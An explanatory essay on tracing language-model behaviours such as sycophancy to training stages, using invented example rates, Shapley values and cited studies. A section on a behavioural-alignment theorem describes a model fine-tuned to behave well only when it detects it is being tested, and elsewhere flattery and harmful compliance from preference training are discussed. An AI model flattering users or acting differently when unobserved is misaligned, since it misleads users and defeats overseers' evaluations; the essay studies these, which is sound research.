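# Where a language model's behaviour comes from: telling apart data, training objective, architecture, alignment training, grounding and prompting

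## The stages that form a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. The program writes by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most of the program consists of numbers called weights, usually billions of them, which are set by training. After training, the model's output depends on the weights and on the context, which is all the text the program can use at that moment.

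A language model's habits, such as readily agreeing with the user, can come from choices made at six stages. The makers choose the training text (data selection), the pretraining objective and the architecture. They then train the model to behave as an assistant (alignment training). Whoever runs the model supplies outside information (grounding) and instructions (prompting). Each is a stage in the sense that someone could have chosen differently there, though the six do not happen strictly one after another.

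### Text, objective and architecture

A language model's makers begin by collecting text such as web pages, program code and academic papers. They remove duplicates, filter out poor material and decide how much of each kind to keep. They measure the result in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens and a final training mix of 5.9 trillion, in which some of the better documents occur more than once. The makers therefore choose how often a document appears as well as whether to include it. Some of the text is synthetic, or machine-generated. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence produced about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026),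 a report on six of its models.

The objective is the task on which training scores the model. For nearly all present-day assistants that task is next-token prediction. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write it as a search for the weights under which the collected text is most probable:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{i} \log P_{\theta}(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \ldots, x_i)$$

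$\theta$ stands for the weights, $D$ for the collection of texts, $x$ for one text in it and $x_i$ for the token at position $i$. Suppose a text reads "the bank refused the loan" and the model has processed everything before the last word. If it gave "loan" a probability of 0.5, that position adds −0.69 to the sum; if it gave 0.01, the position adds −4.6. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the sum. The formula has no term for truth or good advice, so a flattering letter and a severe audit both count only as tokens to predict. Some models are trained with other objectives, such as masked language modelling, in which the model restores hidden words from the text on both sides.

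A model's architecture is how its computation is arranged. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers in which each position in the text draws information from other positions through an operation called attention. In models that predict the next token, attention is causal, meaning each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Without this restriction, the model could copy the next token during training instead of learning to predict it.

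Makers still have a good deal of freedom within this outline. In Olmo 3, three out of every four layers reach back only 4,096 tokens, which limits the computation needed for long texts. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token. Ai2 went further with the small models described in *Introducing Olmicro*, in which 80% of the layers are recurrent, meaning they carry forward a running summary of the text, and only 20% use full attention.

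### From pretraining to the finished assistant

Pretraining is the long training run in which the model processes the collected text under the chosen objective. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens. During the run, the developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that they can resume after a crash and have a record of the training.

Mid-training comes next. It keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully selected mix of text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total, followed by a short run on long documents. K2-Horizon's used far more, about 1.9 trillion tokens in four steps, and the texts lengthened from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens over those steps. Both mixes included instructions and worked reasoning, and K2-Horizon's also included records of software agents at work.

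The model at the end of mid-training is called the base model. It can continue almost any text, but nobody has yet trained it specifically to act as an assistant. The term covers rather different kinds of model. The K2-Horizon team evaluated its models after each step of mid-training and warned against comparing the results directly with those of outside models, because the early instruction and conversation data gave its checkpoints an advantage over ordinary base models.

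Alignment training, also called post-training, is everything after the base model that is meant to shape conduct. It has three main forms.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with responses that its makers want it to imitate. In preference optimisation, a person or another model judges which of two responses is better, and training makes responses like the better one more probable. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate model to predict the judges' choices, then trains the language model to produce responses that the separate model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model's weights directly from the comparisons, without the separate model. Reinforcement learning in general does not require comparisons. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge scores the outcome, and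 training makes successful behaviour more probable. When a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic or code, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Textbooks give these steps in a fixed order of SFT, DPO and RLVR, which Olmo 3 follows. K2-Horizon's largest model departs from it. The team trained five versions of the model with reinforcement learning, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following. It merged their weights into a single model and only then applied SFT to repair the remaining gaps. The team also gave two of the smaller models a brief round of preference optimisation after SFT, because long training had left them prone to repeating themselves. "After reinforcement learning" can therefore refer to different points in training for different models.

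One base model can also lead to several assistants. Ettinger and colleagues developed one base model into a version that reasons at length before answering, a version that answers directly, and a set of experimental versions that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning. Because these versions share a base, any difference between them must have arisen after the base model was trained.

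Alignment training takes much less time than the stages before it. The first Olmo 3 reasoning model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days to train on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining, mid-training and the long-document run took about 47 of those days. Alignment training, including repeated trials to find workable settings, took the remaining nine or so.

### What enters at use

When someone uses the finished model, its weights stay fixed and only the context changes. The context usually begins with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from the company that offers the service, followed by the user's prompt. Either prompt may include a few worked examples, and Xiao and Zhu point out that a model can perform a new task based on such examples without further training.

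Grounding adds material from outside the training text, such as retrieved documents, the results of a search or calculation, or an image. It is different from training a model to handle such material, though the two are easy to confuse. The K2-Horizon version trained for search has that skill stored in its weights, but the pages a search returns are only in the context and are gone when the conversation ends.

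| Stage | What is open to change | Who can change it | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Sources, filters, proportions and repetition of text in pretraining and mid-training | The original maker; others only by continuing pretraining on text of their own | Yes |
| Pretraining objective | What the model has to predict, and from which part of the text | The original maker | Yes |
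| Architecture | Size, kinds of layer, reach of attention | The original maker | The design determines which weights exist; training sets them |
| Alignment training: SFT | Example prompts and responses | The maker, anyone who holds the weights, and customers where a company offers fine-tuning | Yes |
| Alignment training: preference optimisation | Pairs of responses, choice of judges, method | Mostly the maker and holders of the weights | Yes |
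| Alignment training: reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring rules, length of training | Mostly the maker and holders of the weights, at greater cost | Yes |
| Grounding | Documents, search results, tool outputs, images | The company that runs the service, often the user | No |
| Prompting | System prompt, wording of the request, examples | The company that runs the service and the user | No |

Fewer people can act on the early stages in the table than on the later ones. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) notes that many people who build on released models cannot access the original pretraining text or cannot alter it. They start from a model with well-developed tendencies and work on it using the later stages. They can also put a filter between the model and the user, which changes what the user receives without changing the model.

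### Three questions about one behaviour

Suppose a user shows an assistant a plan for a café that would lose money on every cup it sold, and the assistant calls the plan excellent. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy. Asking where it comes from involves at least three questions, and invented figures can show how much their answers can differ. Each figure is the number of plainly unworkable plans, out of a hundred, that a model endorses.

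A behaviour's first appearance is the earliest checkpoint at which an investigator can measure it. If the base model endorses 40 of the hundred plans, a checkpoint from shortly before mid-training endorses about as many, and older checkpoints write too incoherently to score, then the first appearance falls late in pretraining. The tendency could be older, since being unable to score the earlier checkpoints is not evidence that it was absent.

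A stage effect is the difference in behaviour between the actual model and the model its makers would have produced by skipping a stage or replacing it with a stated alternative. If the finished assistant endorses 75 plans, and an otherwise identical model that skipped preference optimisation endorses 45, the effect of preference optimisation is 30 plans. A claim about a stage effect has to include the alternative, because the size of the effect depends on it. If the other model had instead gone through preference optimisation with experienced investors as judges, the effect might be 50 plans, or 10.

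Sencar and colleagues wanted a model to follow a framework of Islamic ethics and trained three versions: a baseline, one with about 2,800 additional SFT examples curated by experts, and one with those examples plus about 5,400 preference pairs. On 150 new prompts, experts who did not know which model was which preferred the SFT version to the baseline in 51.3% of judgements and the baseline in 14.4%. Adding the pairs made much less difference, 28.0% against 20.9%, and chance could explain that gap. Because the pairs came after SFT, when much of the improvement had already happened, and no version was trained with the pairs alone, the result does not show that preference pairs work poorly for this purpose.

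The best stage at which to change a behaviour is the one where an intervention alters it most reliably for the money and effort it takes, whether or not the behaviour began there. For the café plan, that could be the system prompt. Adding one sentence that tells the model to set out the costs before giving a verdict might reduce the endorsements to 15 by the same afternoon. A company that releases its weights for others to run has no control over their system prompts, so it might pay for new preference data instead.

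In the invented case, the flattery first appears in late pretraining, depends heavily on preference optimisation and is easiest to correct by prompting. In real cases, too, a behaviour can arise at one stage and be dealt with at another. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI traced its models' tendency to mention goblins to a faulty reward signal in training, but dealt with it in GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun, by adding an instruction to its coding tool.

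### Why open lineages matter

An investigator needs earlier checkpoints to answer the first question, and usually needs the means to retrain a model to answer the second. Few developers provide either. Ai2 observes that researchers often have only the final weights, without the intermediate checkpoints, data or code.

A lineage is the sequence of checkpoints from one pretraining run to one released model. In an open lineage, the makers publish the checkpoints, the training data and the code. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists several open lineages, including one for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller Ai2 model. Its five checkpoints are the base model, SFT, DPO, a first round of reinforcement learning and the final model. Anyone can give all five the same hundred business plans and see where the count jumps. Some makers also release checkpoints from during pretraining. Ai2 released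 1,707 of these across five Olmicro models, and K2-Horizon has 380 across six models.

Such a series shows where in training a change occurs, but attributing the change to a particular choice requires a second run that differs in that choice. Public data and code are essential for this. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) started from OLMo 2 1B at step 1,907,359 of pretraining, just before mid-training. It loaded the published weights and the optimiser state, the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment, and reran mid-training with Ai2's configuration. It then took a treated model and a control through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR with identical settings.

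Public data also lets researchers trace a behaviour to specific examples within a training stage. Preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when they were framed as fiction. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had traced part of this change to individual training pairs in which the preferred response complied with such a request and the rejected one discouraged it. With only the finished model, the team could have observed the behaviour but would have had to guess at its source.

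The standard objection to work of this kind, that open lineages are too weak to reveal much about the systems people use, is less convincing than it used to be. Pythia, the 2023 suite on which much of the early research relied, scores around chance at its largest size on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge. By contrast, the makers of a 375-billion-weight model report results close to those of some recent commercial systems on several tests of agent work. Small models still have the advantage that researchers can afford to train them repeatedly. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on a single machine with eight processors. K2-Horizon offers ready-made comparisons. Its models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights, one of conventional design and the other using only part of its weights for each token, processed identical batches of text at every step, so the order and content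 of the data cannot explain a difference between them.

Many other releases are only open-weight. Their makers publish the finished model but withhold the training data and sometimes the base model too, as Ettinger and colleagues note of Qwen 3 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Outsiders can train such a model further but cannot go back to an earlier point in its training. The makers of a closed model also withhold the weights, and the public can use it only through an app or a paid interface. Outsiders can vary the prompt and the grounding, and in some cases buy a limited form of fine-tuning. Only the company can rerun the earlier stages, and when it publishes an explanation of the model's behaviour, as OpenAI did with the goblins, outsiders don't have the checkpoints to test it.

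## Why separate the stages, and why one behaviour can fit several

A company that wants its assistant to flatter people less could act at any of the six stages, though it may not be able to change some of them if another firm trained the model. Its choice among the rest affects how much the work costs, how easily the company can undo it, and what else changes in the model.

A company can add a sentence to the system prompt in minutes and delete it the same day. Collecting new preference data costs more, but a company that kept the earlier checkpoint can go back to it. A change to the pretraining text, such as a new filter, is much harder to reverse, because the company would have to repeat most of a run that can last weeks and then redo the alignment training.

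Side effects, such as the harmful compliance that came with Olmo's preference training, are harder to predict than costs. A filter that removes flattering text from pretraining data could also remove much of the material from which a model learns about wedding speeches and letters of reference.

A repair at the wrong stage can also hide a behaviour without removing its cause. OpenAI's instruction about goblins, for instance, presumably left the habit in place for anyone who used GPT-5.5 without it. That may be good enough for a company that controls every prompt, but it is risky if customers can fine-tune the model, because the new training might bring the habit back.

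### From "biased data" to stages

Before language models became assistants, researchers had a version of this argument about systems that classify images or score job applicants. Much of it was about the phrase "biased data", which the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag thought was too broad to help anyone fix a system. Their paper *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) divides the sources of harm into six kinds, according to where each enters a system's development and use. The revised version, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2021), has seven.

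The revised paper opens with two imaginary colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women with heart attacks and retrains the model, and its results for women improve. Her co-worker has a model that predicts a job candidate's suitability from a résumé, and it rates women lower. He also adds more data on women, but nothing changes. His model learned from people's ratings of earlier candidates, which were skewed, and the added ratings had the same skew.

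Suresh and Guttag explain the difference by following the data through a chain of functions. A sampling function, *s*, determines which cases enter the dataset. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn what the makers care about into recorded features and labels. Training then produces the model, *f*. In the heart-attack case the problem was in *s*, which sampled too few women. In the hiring case it was in *t*, because a rating is only a stand-in for being good at the job. Gathering more examples changes *s* but not *t*.

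Preference data for a language model resembles the hiring case. A judge's choice between two replies is used as a proxy for their quality. If the judges enjoy praise, another ten thousand comparisons from the same judges will keep teaching the model to flatter.

Matching the repair to the source is a sensible default, but the framework allows exceptions. Suresh and Guttag use the term "historical bias" for cases where the data accurately reflect the world but a model's makers do not want to reproduce that world. They suggest that deliberately over- or under-sampling some groups may counter this bias, even though the original sampling was not at fault. They also chose not to include a checklist pairing each harm with a repair, because they did not want to imply that a complete set of solutions exists.

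The seventh source, which the 2019 version lacked, is "learning bias", in which modelling choices widen a performance gap between groups. The newer version cites Hooker (2021), whose *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset. Its examples include pruning, where developers delete weights to make a model more compact. With less capacity, the model keeps what it has learned about frequent features but gets worse on rare ones, even though the data is unchanged.

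Hooker's case is partly practical, since changing a model's design can be less work than collecting comprehensive data. As *Bias in the Machine?* presents her argument, fixing the data works only if the developers know in advance which attributes cause the harm and have labelled them completely and reliably. A hospital might manage that for its patient records, but it is hard to see how anyone would do it for flattery in several trillion tokens of web text.

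By 2025 the division into stages described both how researchers classified problems and how companies organised their staff. Raffel (2025), in *The Five Camps of Language Model Development*, sorts developers into those who work on architecture and objective, pretraining data, post-training, engineering, and prompts and context. The engineering camp, which trains larger models for longer, matches none of the six stages, where size is part of architecture. He thinks semi-isolated teams, one for each camp, build many of the leading models, and he caricatures each camp as believing that its own work matters most.

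Raffel doubts that development divides this way. He asks, for example, how developers could design pretraining filters around the behaviours that post-training is meant to bring out. His short essay has no measurements and is about progress in capability, but the objection also applies to tracing behaviour. If the best filter depends on the alignment training that follows, so does the effect of any filter, and a team that tests its filter with one alignment training recipe has evidence only for that recipe.

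This is evidence against treating the stages as separate causes whose effects simply add up. They are still separate choices, because a developer can change the filter and keep the alignment training, or the reverse, even when the effect of changing one depends on the other.

### Two sources of one behaviour

Pruning hurts rare groups because they are rare in the data, so the harm comes from both the data and the pruning and is hard to assign to one stage. Suresh and Guttag note that a more even sample could also help prevent it.

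In an invented example, models A and B each endorse 40 out of 100 unworkable business plans. An investigator suspects two sources in each model: web forums full of mutual encouragement in the pretraining text, and preference pairs in which the judges chose the more flattering reply. With unlimited money, the investigator trains versions of each model with both sources, with only one, and with neither. Neutral discussion pages of the same length replace the forums when they are left out, and an equal number of pairs chosen for accuracy alone replace the flattering pairs. Each row below is a 2×2 table written on one line.

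| Invented model | Neither source | Pretraining text only | Tuning only | Both sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 5% | 6% | 40% |
| Model B | 2% | 38% | 39% | 40% |

In Model A, the two sources interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. The text alone adds 3 points and the tuning alone adds 4, but together they add 38. Perhaps the model learns from the forums how enthusiasts write, and the tuning makes that its normal way of answering. The usual measure of interaction takes the rate with both sources, subtracts the rate with each one alone, and adds back the rate with neither. For Model A this gives 40 − 5 − 6 + 2 = 31 points.

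Model B's behaviour is overdetermined, meaning either source is enough to produce it. The interaction is 40 − 38 − 39 + 2 = −35 points, because a second source adds almost nothing once one is present.

Removing the text from the finished model lowers the rate by 34 points in Model A and by 1 in Model B. Removing the tuning lowers it by 35 and 2 points, respectively. An investigator who removed one source at a time from Model B would rule out both and look for a third, although removing both together would bring the rate down to 2%. In Model A, the two drops add up to 69 points, more than the 40 points that could be lost, so they cannot be shares of a total.

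Comparing checkpoints from an open lineage would be misleading in a different way. Model A's base endorses 5 plans and its finished version endorses 40, so tuning appears to be the source. Model B's base already endorses 38, so pretraining appears to be the source. Both conclusions are roughly right about when the behaviour first appeared, but they are poor guides to fixing it. Filtering the forums out of Model A's pretraining data would have worked almost as well as changing its preference pairs, while the same filter on Model B would have wasted a pretraining run.

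A lineage contains only the two conditions in which the text is present, so the "tuning only" figure has to come from another base model. Cross-tuning, which fine-tunes each of two base models on both of two instruction datasets, is one practical way to approximate it.

Whether two sources interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or ratios. If the four rates were 2, 10, 10 and 50%, the joint effect would be 48 points, far more than the 16 points from adding the separate effects. But each source would multiply the rate by five and the two together by 25, so there would be no interaction in ratios. Model A shows an interaction on either scale, since multiplying its separate ratios gives a predicted rate of only 15%. Model B's result could instead come from a ceiling in the test. If only about 40 of the hundred plans are plausible enough for any model to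 endorse, a second source could not push the rate higher. Scoring how strongly the model praises each plan would help to rule out this explanation.

Masking occurs when a later stage hides a tendency that an earlier one produced. Suppose the forums are the same but the preference pairs now penalise praise. Model C endorses 2% of the plans with neither source, 38% with the forum text only, 2% with the tuning only and 3% with both. To anyone who tests only the finished assistant, it looks like a model that never had the habit. But the forums may still have left the tendency in the weights. If a customer fine-tunes Model C to write cheerful sales copy, it could become much more flattering than a model given the same fine-tuning but never trained on the forums.

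### Why dividing the credit does not help

People who ask where a behaviour comes from often want an answer in percentages. The best-known rule for dividing credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and noting how much the rate changes when each one arrives. A source's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders:

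$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ sources, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out source $i$, and $v(S)$ is the rate when only the sources in $S$ are present. Two sources can be added in only two orders, so each source's value is the average of two differences.

| Invented model | Shapley value of the text | Shapley value of the tuning |
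|---|---|---|
| Model A | ½[(5 − 2) + (40 − 6)] = 18.5 | ½[(6 − 2) + (40 − 5)] = 19.5 |
| Model B | ½[(38 − 2) + (40 − 39)] = 18.5 | ½[(39 − 2) + (40 − 38)] = 19.5 |

The credit is split the same way in Models A and B. In Model A, the text has a small effect when added first and a large effect when added second. The reverse is true in Model B, but averaging over the two orders hides this difference. In both models, pretraining text accounts for 49% of the flattery and tuning for 51%, yet the practical advice would be to change either source in Model A, and both or neither in Model B. The text's credit is also 18.5 in Model C, although the tuning's is −17.5.

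Shapley values are a reasonable basis for paying the suppliers of training data, because they always add up to the whole change, here 38 points, and give interchangeable sources equal credit. The four rates are more informative for choosing where to intervene, and calculating the exact Shapley values requires them anyway.

The work required for the calculation also grows quickly with the number of stages. Six stages with two settings each make 64 combinations. Grounding and prompting can vary without further training, but the other four stages would still require 16 sets of weights from eight pretraining runs. This is a major reason researchers try to estimate a stage's contribution without retraining.

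### What takes the place of a missing stage

Removing pretraining entirely would leave a network of random weights that produces noise. It would not endorse plans, write poems or do arithmetic. If we credit a stage with every behaviour that disappears when we remove it, pretraining is wholly responsible for everything a model does, which doesn't help explain any particular behaviour.

The effect of a stage must therefore be measured against a specific alternative, and training text has many. If the maker of Model A had replaced the forums with product reviews, which are also somewhat enthusiastic, instead of neutral pages, the rate might have fallen only to 25%, and the effect of the forums would be 15 points instead of 34. The maker could also drop the forums and train on less text, but that would mix the effect of their content with the effect of a smaller dataset. The right comparison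 depends on the decision being made. A maker deciding whether to license a particular archive of reviews, for example, should compare the forums with that archive.

Alignment training raises a similar problem. A base model given a business plan may continue the user's message with more of the plan. If we count that as a refusal to flatter, we would conclude that alignment training introduced flattery, when it may only have taught the model to reply. Presenting the plan within a written dialogue partly solves this, but the prompt then becomes another possible source of the behaviour.

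The stages also overlap. The mid-training mixes of Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon included instructions, which gave their base models something like SFT before alignment training officially began. If Model A's maker had included flattering question-and-answer pairs in mid-training, the model's "text only" rate might be 25% instead of 5%, and removing the later tuning would seem to matter much less.

Web text can also blur the line between pretraining and preference training. People publish what assistants write, and later crawls collect it, so a new model's pretraining text can carry the results of an older model's preference training. When a model acts as the judge in preference optimisation, its choices depend on its own pretraining. A retrieved page counts as grounding unless it contains an instruction that the assistant follows, in which case it works as a prompt.

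Because a stage is defined as a point of choice, question-and-answer pairs in mid-training belong to data selection, where a maker could have left them out. They still affect the model differently from ordinary web pages, so describing an experiment only as "pretraining data removed" omits the most important detail, which is the kind of data removed.

### What the formal results prove

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would settle its value. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out the vocabulary for research on the inner workings of models. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available interactions cannot tell apart. The paper gives the example of two iron filings, one of them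 magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Similarly, an investigator who can only count endorsements by the finished assistant cannot tell models A and B apart.

The main proofs address related questions, so applying them to stages takes some care. In *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024), Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues ask whether a model's test loss, its average prediction error on new text of the kind it trained on, determines how it behaves. They trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no *a* follows a *b*. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in the data and the loss does not constrain how a model continues it.

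Their transformer nevertheless matched the counts in 43.7% of its completions of such prompts, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models, one given extra helpful examples and the other poisoned ones, reached the same minimal loss but matched the counts at very different rates. Since the loss could not explain the ordinary model's behaviour, Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Two developers could therefore use the same text and objective, reach equally good scores, and still produce models that behave differently on unusual prompts.

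The strict version of this result assumes that some prompts have zero probability in the data. If every possible sequence had some chance of occurring, a perfect fit would determine all of a model's answers. Reizinger and colleagues therefore add a looser version about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start with a simplified model of text for which earlier work had proved that this ability emerges. For any tolerance, however small, and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct a second distribution that is within that tolerance of the first but gives the wrong answer. The proof shows that such a distribution exists but gives no reason to think that training would find it, and trained models do learn in context.

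In the same paper, Reizinger and colleagues note that different sets of weights can compute the same function and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. They cite an experiment in which models with equal pretraining loss differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning. Two base models could thus respond identically to a hundred business plans, go through identical alignment training, and then flatter users at different rates because of a difference that existed before the tuning.

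*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers whether good behaviour in tests can establish that a model will behave well elsewhere. Its theorem assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of interactions, that the models under consideration can respond to clues that they are in a test, and that two of them behave identically throughout the test but differently outside it. Each possible test result is then as likely from one of these two models as from the other, so no rule based on the results can tell them apart.

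The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which supplies the pair of models that cannot be distinguished. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. To show that the assumption is realistic, he fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one.

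One of his examples shows why this matters when choosing which stage to change. An agent has to cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half the layouts after deployment. One imagined agent uses the rails to find its way and fails without them. Another has a second aim, to take fewer steps, and takes missing rails as a sign that it can risk a shortcut. Both pass every test. More varied training layouts might well fix the first agent, but the second would probably need a different objective.

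Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and deployment:

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

$V$ is the largest possible difference between testing and real use in the probability of any kind of action. $R$ records which of the two settings the model is in, and $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's observations, $Z$, reveal about $R$. If they reveal 0.02 nats of information (a nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of a bit), the probability of any action can differ by at most 20 percentage points. One possible remedy is therefore to make tests look like ordinary use. But bringing $I(Z;R)$ close to zero would be hard, because $Z$ includes everything the model can observe, including the subject and style of the requests.

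### Interventions that separate the explanations

Both sets of proofs limit the evidence, one to how well a model fits its data and the other to how it behaves in tests. An investigator who can retrain a model, or train it further, can gather more evidence. The table lists explanations that fit the same evidence and a step that should distinguish them, with figures from the invented models where they apply.

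| Rival explanations | Shared evidence | Further step | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction or overdetermination | The finished model endorses 40% | Pretrain without the suspect text, then repeat the tuning | 6% under interaction, 39% under overdetermination |
| Overdetermination or an unknown third source | Removing either suspect alone changes little | Remove both together | About 2% if the two suspects suffice, close to 40% if a third source does |
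| A tendency that tuning erased or one that it masked | The finished model endorses 3% | Fine-tune it on new material, alongside a control that never had the suspect text | A masked tendency returns more strongly than in the control |
| General good conduct or conduct that depends on test cues | The model passes its tests | Repeat the requests without the cues | Only the cue-dependent model changes |

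Each step needs to be repeated. With a hundred plans and a rate near 40%, the standard error is about 5 points, so Model B's drops of 1 and 2 points are too small to distinguish from zero or from each other. Training runs also vary with their random starting weights, which is why Reizinger and colleagues averaged over 20 of them. Few investigators could afford 20 pretraining runs of a large model for every condition.

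The conclusion also needs careful wording, because, as Joshi and colleagues warn, showing that a component is sufficient for a behaviour does not show that it is necessary. In Model B, the forums are sufficient, since adding them to a model with neither source raises its rate of flattery from 2% to 38%, but they are not necessary, since removing them from the finished model only lowers the rate from 40% to 39%. "The flattery comes from the pretraining text" could mean that the text is sufficient or that it is necessary. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed.

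They also separate the average effect of an intervention from what would have happened in one particular case. Retraining can show that the forums raise the rate of endorsement. It is harder to explain why the assistant praised one person's café last Tuesday, because that requires specifying what would have stayed the same in the retrained model. Retraining changes nearly all the weights at once, and even the same model can give a different reply when it samples again.

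## Experiments that change one stage and hold the others fixed

Few investigators can retrain a model for every comparison they want to make, so most use designs that require less training but leave some rival explanation open. From weakest to strongest, the four main designs are comparing a base model with its released version, examining every checkpoint in a model's lineage, training several versions of one base model by different routes, and training a model for every combination of the choices under study.

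### Base model against released version

The simplest experiment is to give the same test to a base model and to the assistant built from it. The difference between their results on that test is the combined effect of all the alignment training. The comparison cannot show which part of alignment training was responsible. It can also mislead if the test fails to bring out a tendency the base model has, as when a base model continues a business plan instead of judging it.

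Two studies disagree about whether base models follow cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most base models rarely followed cues, and concludes that alignment tuning largely shapes this behaviour. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that most base models do follow cues when the question is given as plain text. They traced the behaviour to a few attention heads, small units that each carry out one attention operation, which were already active in the base models. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, activated the same heads in chat format. Testing those base models only in chat format would therefore have missed the behaviour, though format may not explain the whole disagreement.

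Comparing only the base model with the final one can also hide changes from different training stages that partly cancel out. *OLA* (2026) compared 32-billion-parameter base models with their later versions on prompts that mix languages. Versions trained with SFT and preference optimisation answered in Korean more often than the base models, even where the user would expect English. Versions trained with RLVR answered in Korean less often than those versions, but still more often than the base models.

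### Reading every checkpoint

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints released from intermediate training stages. They asked for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. The SFT checkpoint chose the monarch every time. When they put the same question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, it chose the monarch in 93% of them. The number 42, however, made up 73% of the answers to a plain request for a random number but only 13% after rewording. Vo and colleagues call a preference deep if it persists across such changes in wording and shallow if it does not.

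Across 4,442 such requests, the share with a deep bias rose only slightly, from 9.8% in the base model to 10.8% after SFT and 12.6% after the final reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the share with a shallow bias rose from 8.0% to 25.0% to 38.9%. A single rate combining the two would have suggested that alignment training caused about two-thirds of the final model's bias, even though it added little to the deep bias, which survives rewording.

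The rate of deep biases could stay steady even if new ones replaced old ones, so Vo and colleagues checked whether the SFT model's favourite answer was already the base model's favourite. It was in 62.3% of the deepest biases and 20.7% of the shallowest, which means that more than a third of the answers were new even among the deepest biases.

Checkpoints saved during pretraining can show a behaviour strengthening and then weakening. *CxMP* (2026), a test of whether models understand grammatical constructions, tracked biases towards certain answers through the training of OLMo 2. The biases started low, rose, and gradually declined towards the end.

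A lineage still has no second run for comparison. In Olmo 3, the data, the training method and the total amount of training all change at once between checkpoints, so the rise in shallow bias after DPO might come from the preference pairs or from more training on assistant-style text of any kind. The comparison between base and SFT is harder still to interpret, because Vo and colleagues had to use a simple question-and-answer template for the base model.

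### Fine-tuning the earlier checkpoints

Researchers can also start new training from checkpoints. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, took evenly spaced checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on the same data, so the amount of pretraining varied while the fine-tuning stayed the same.

One of the tasks, MNLI, tests whether a model can tell if a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Given four worked examples in the prompt, the untuned checkpoints did not improve on this task during pretraining. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, however, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones, up to about step 424,000. Pretraining had therefore improved the model in a way that prompting did not reveal. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage, the untuned model improved during pretraining,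 and fine-tuning brought no further gain at any checkpoint.

The MNLI result is a latent tendency, here meaning something already in the weights that shows only after later training. Researchers who test only by prompting can therefore date a behaviour's first appearance too late. But later checkpoints may learn faster from any examples, in which case they need not contain anything specific to MNLI. Fine-tuning the same checkpoints on a task with arbitrary, made-up labels would help separate the two explanations.

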